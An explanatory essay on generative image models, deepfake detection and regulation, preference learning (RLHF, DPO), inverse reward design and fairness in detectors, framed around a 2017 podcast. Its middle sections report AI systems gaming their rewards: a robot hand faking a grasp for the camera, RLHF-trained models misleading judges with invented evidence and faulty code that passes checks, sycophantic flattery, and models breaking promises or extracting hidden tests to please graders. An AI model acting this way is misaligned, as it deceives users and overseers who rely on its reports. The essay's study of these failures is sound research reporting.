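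Mallah was most excited about conditional GANs, which let a user decide what the picture should contain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, gave the generator a map s that labelled each part of a street scene as road, car, tree and so on. It produced a matching picture of 2048 × 1024 pixels, and a user could turn trees into buildings by changing their label. The objective becomes

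E[log D(s, x)] + E[log(1 − D(s, G(s)))]

The discriminator now receives the map as well as the picture, so a realistic street with a car in the wrong place is no longer good enough.

Finn hoped that GANs would also learn to produce speech, language and behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that GANs could not model data such as words, which cannot change slightly the way a pixel's colour can. The generator needs small changes because it learns from how they affect the discriminator's output. Later language models learned by predicting the next word instead.

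GANs later lost their lead in images too, when Dhariwal and Nichol got better results with diffusion models in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise ε to a picture and has a network predict the noise, measuring its error as ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², where x_t is the noisy picture and t the amount of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training has no opposing network that could get too far ahead, and the model covers more of the variety in its training data than a GAN does. The drawback is that diffusion models usually take longer to make a picture. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared a leading model of each kind and found similar quality, but the diffusion model was four times as large.

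### Finn's warning about fake video

Finn worried that people would put fake images and videos into the media. She said software might be able to detect them, but the public might believe them anyway: "If you see something, you're very likely to believe it". When Conn asked for a remedy, Finn suggested that media and social media websites try to detect fakes and block them or attach a warning. She added that she had not thought about it much and that nobody had a solution yet.

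Neither guest used the word "deepfake", which had only just begun to appear in the press. It came from the username of a Reddit user who started posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in late 2017. Most early face-swapping programs did not use GANs. They trained one network to compress pictures of two people's faces and a separate network for each person to rebuild them, then used one person's network to rebuild that person's face with the other's expressions. Finn was right about the danger, but it did not depend on GANs, the technique she was discussing.

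People are poor at spotting fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Software does better on fakes of a kind it has seen before. In Facebook's 2020 detection contest, the top program on the public test videos got about 83% right, but a different program had the best result on a hidden set, with only 65%. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested freely available video detectors on fakes circulating online in 2024, and the detectors scored about half as well as on older tests.

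Even a good detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose that 1% of a million videos are fake and a detector is right 90% of the time. It would catch 9,000 fakes but also flag 99,000 genuine videos. A platform that blocked every flagged video would mostly remove real footage, so a warning label seems safer.

Labels may not do enough. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake, and so did many who said they believed the warning. Some may have thought the task required them to use the video, so the experiments probably overstate the effect. The results still support Finn's point about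 seeing and believing, and they count against labeling, which is half of her remedy.

An alternative is to record where genuine material comes from. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches to a file a signed record of what made it and how it has changed. This avoids guesswork when the record is there, but a screenshot doesn't carry it and many sites delete it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

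### Labelling and removal duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. The code of practice is voluntary and describes practical ways to comply. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

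Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must label it, although the Act exempts people acting privately. The companies that supply the systems must build in marks that software can read. According to the law firm Cobalt, generators on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and nobody has to mark older content. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

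The EU has gone further on sexual deepfakes and banned the tools. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from supplying AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. Using any system for that purpose is illegal too. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, so there has been almost no time to see how well the ban works.

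The United States has concentrated on removing fake images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms don't need a detector for this, because the victim knows the image is fake. The Act doesn't cover faked political speeches. California passed a separate law requiring large AI companies to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free tool to find them. In 2025, the state moved the law's starting date to 2 August 2026.

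Finn had wanted platforms to look for fakes. The EU's Digital Services Act partly meets her suggestion by requiring the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and listing prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. China's rules come closer. Since September 2025, they have required platforms to check uploads for hidden AI marks and to label material the platforms suspect is AI-generated.

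## Telling a system what to do: human preferences, inverse reward design and fairness

Unlike AlphaZero, a robot that sets the table has no score to aim at. As Finn put it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the real world "doesn't just give you a score function", so somebody has to supply one. The two safety papers discussed in the episode offer ways to do so. Fairness is even harder to specify, because people disagree about what they want.

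### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate or put into a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, based a training method on this ability. The program starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. Mallah compared this to an optometrist's eye test. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains the program to score as highly as possible, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

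The reward model predicts people's choices with this formula:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model gives to clips 1 and 2. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer clip 1. The error is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person does, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if not. Gradient descent adjusts the model to make such errors smaller. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer one question in ten at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

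With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, a program acting at random rarely passes other cars, so human judges helped by giving credit for catching up with them.

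The best-known result is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function, which produced a less elegant backflip. But they judged the backflips themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an untrained person would have done.

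Finn liked that people could give feedback throughout training, and the experiments support her view. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, one program learned to avoid losing points at *Pong* but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. She also said that if a system succeeded in optimising for your preferences, you could "basically guarantee" behaviour you would be happy with, but OpenAI had published a counterexample seven months earlier. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.

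Finn's statement is true if "your preferences" means what you would want if you could see everything. But training can use only people's judgments of what they did see, and the hand was good at getting favorable judgments. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended.

### From robots to chatbots

AI companies later used the same method to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

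E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

Finn later helped to simplify this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the objective above. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

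r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a developer can put this expression into the preference formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the formula predicts an 80% chance that people prefer the first. In tests on summaries and short dialogues, using models with up to six billion connection strengths, the method did at least as well as standard RLHF.

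Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still depends on people judging answers correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. In a programming test, it learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tended to run. With more time, the judges would probably have caught more errors, but companies that need many comparisons can't give each one much time either.

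### Sycophancy and reward-seeking

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The update was a mistake even though it met Finn's standard, behaviour that people are happy with, in the trial.

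A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose a language model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers one point more than answers that correct the user. The best policy endorses the belief 54% of the time with β at 1, and 76% of the time with β at 0.5, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones, a gap they trace to bias in people's comparisons. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to raise it. A model that hardly ever endorses the false belief before training changes very little. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement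 just large enough to prevent the rise.

The problem remains when an automatic grader replaces the human judges. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for the grader's approval itself in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training, on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task.

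| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. These versions were not the o3 released to the public, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the mainly coding-related settings they tested. But released models also try to game their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its trial submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same tools.

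### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design is for designers who write a reward function but leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function doesn't cover it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

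The researchers' robot instead treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a particular reward function if that function leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·V)

Here w̃ is the reward function Alice wrote and w* is the one she really wants. V measures how well the robot behaves in the training setting, judged by w*, when it follows w̃. β represents Alice's skill as a designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible w* from w̃. The training setting had no lava, so a penalty for lava, a bonus for it and no mention of it would all have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't tell from w̃ which of the three Alice wants.

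Suppose a detour is worth 2 points, and a shortcut across lava is worth 6 plus the value of the lava, which could be −10, 0 or +10. A literal robot counts the lava as 0 and takes the shortcut. A robot that averages over the three possibilities also gets 6, so uncertainty alone does not change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the robot cautious, so it compares the worst cases, −4 for the shortcut and 2 for the detour, and takes the detour.

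"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design ran into lava substantially less often than robots that took their reward function literally. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and got 50 raw measurements of each square instead. It still avoided lava when the reward function used those measurements directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, since it could easily mistake a lava square for the target.

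The researchers acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. They also noted that their reward functions were simple weighted sums, and that the method cannot be expected to work unless one of the candidates is close to the true reward function. Mallah praised the paper without mentioning that FLI had helped to fund it.

A year later, in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) dealt with some of the uncertainty by asking the designer questions. In their example, Alice taught a program to book cheap non-stop flights but forgot to say that she dislikes flying overnight. The program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another that would book an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more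 than $2 to her. After as few as five questions, the method did better in new settings than the original, although a computer model of a designer gave the answers. In 2021 Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Anca Dragan, one of the original researchers, had a program look for situations where a reward function might fail and show them to the designer.

Inverse reward design has not become a standard way to train chatbots, and the amount of computation it requires is a likely reason. The method involves finding the best behaviour for many different reward functions. This is feasible on a small grid, but with a large language model each reward function could require its own training run.

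### Fairness

Finn mentioned a tutorial and a keynote on fairness at NIPS, the field's main conference, in December 2017. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt gave the tutorial, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. In the keynote, *The Trouble with Bias*, Kate Crawford argued that researchers had focused on unfair decisions, such as who gets a loan, and neglected how systems stereotype people.

Finn said that it was hard to build a fair system without a definition of fairness. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had already proved that several reasonable definitions usually cannot all hold at once. Health insurance, one of Finn's examples, illustrates the conflict. If two groups differ in how often their members become seriously ill, an insurer's program that flags people likely to become ill usually cannot meet all of those definitions.

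| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who become ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged (20% missed) | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged (80% correctly) | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of ill people in each. Yet a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false flag. In general,

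false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

where p is the share of the group that becomes ill and precision is the share of flags that are correct. If p differs between the groups, the other three rates cannot all be equal unless the program makes no false flags at all or catches nobody. The insurer has to decide which kind of error matters most.

A 2016 dispute concerned the fairness of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have a high risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica was right.

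Finn's main example was a self-driving car that learns from streets where nearly everyone is white and then has trouble recognising people of colour. Definitions of fairness conflict much less in this case, because researchers mostly compare how often detectors miss people across groups. When a detector mistakes a post for a person, there is no one to assign to a group.

Studies of whether pedestrian detectors do worse on people with darker skin have still reached different results. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found that standard detectors did. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) at first agreed, reporting in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* that eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often by 7.5 percentage points. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revised version used the same eight detectors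 and the same number of labelled pedestrians, but reported that the detectors missed 29.7% of dark-skinned people and 30.2% of light-skinned people, which is not a significant difference. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence in either direction.

The age gap was about 20 percentage points in both versions. In the revised one, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did significantly worse on children. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children look smaller in the picture. Only 3% of the pedestrians whose age they labelled were children, so a shortage of examples, which was Finn's explanation for racial bias, may also contribute. The detectors also missed more women than men at night, but not during the day.

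Recent work has not settled whether skin tone affects how well detectors find people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that YOLO11, a widely used general detector, found between 82% and 83% of people across demographic groups and did slightly better on darker skin. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which detection was less precise for darker-skinned people in poor light. They tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European cities and found a bias against people seen from the side, which matters because these people are often crossing the road. They still considered fairness in pedestrian detection understudied.

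Finn also warned that systems trained on human data would inherit human biases. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) applies this to the decision to stop for a pedestrian, in which human drivers show racial and gender bias. Cars driven by language models can show such bias too. A better pedestrian detector would not correct it, because the car decides whether to stop after detecting the pedestrian.
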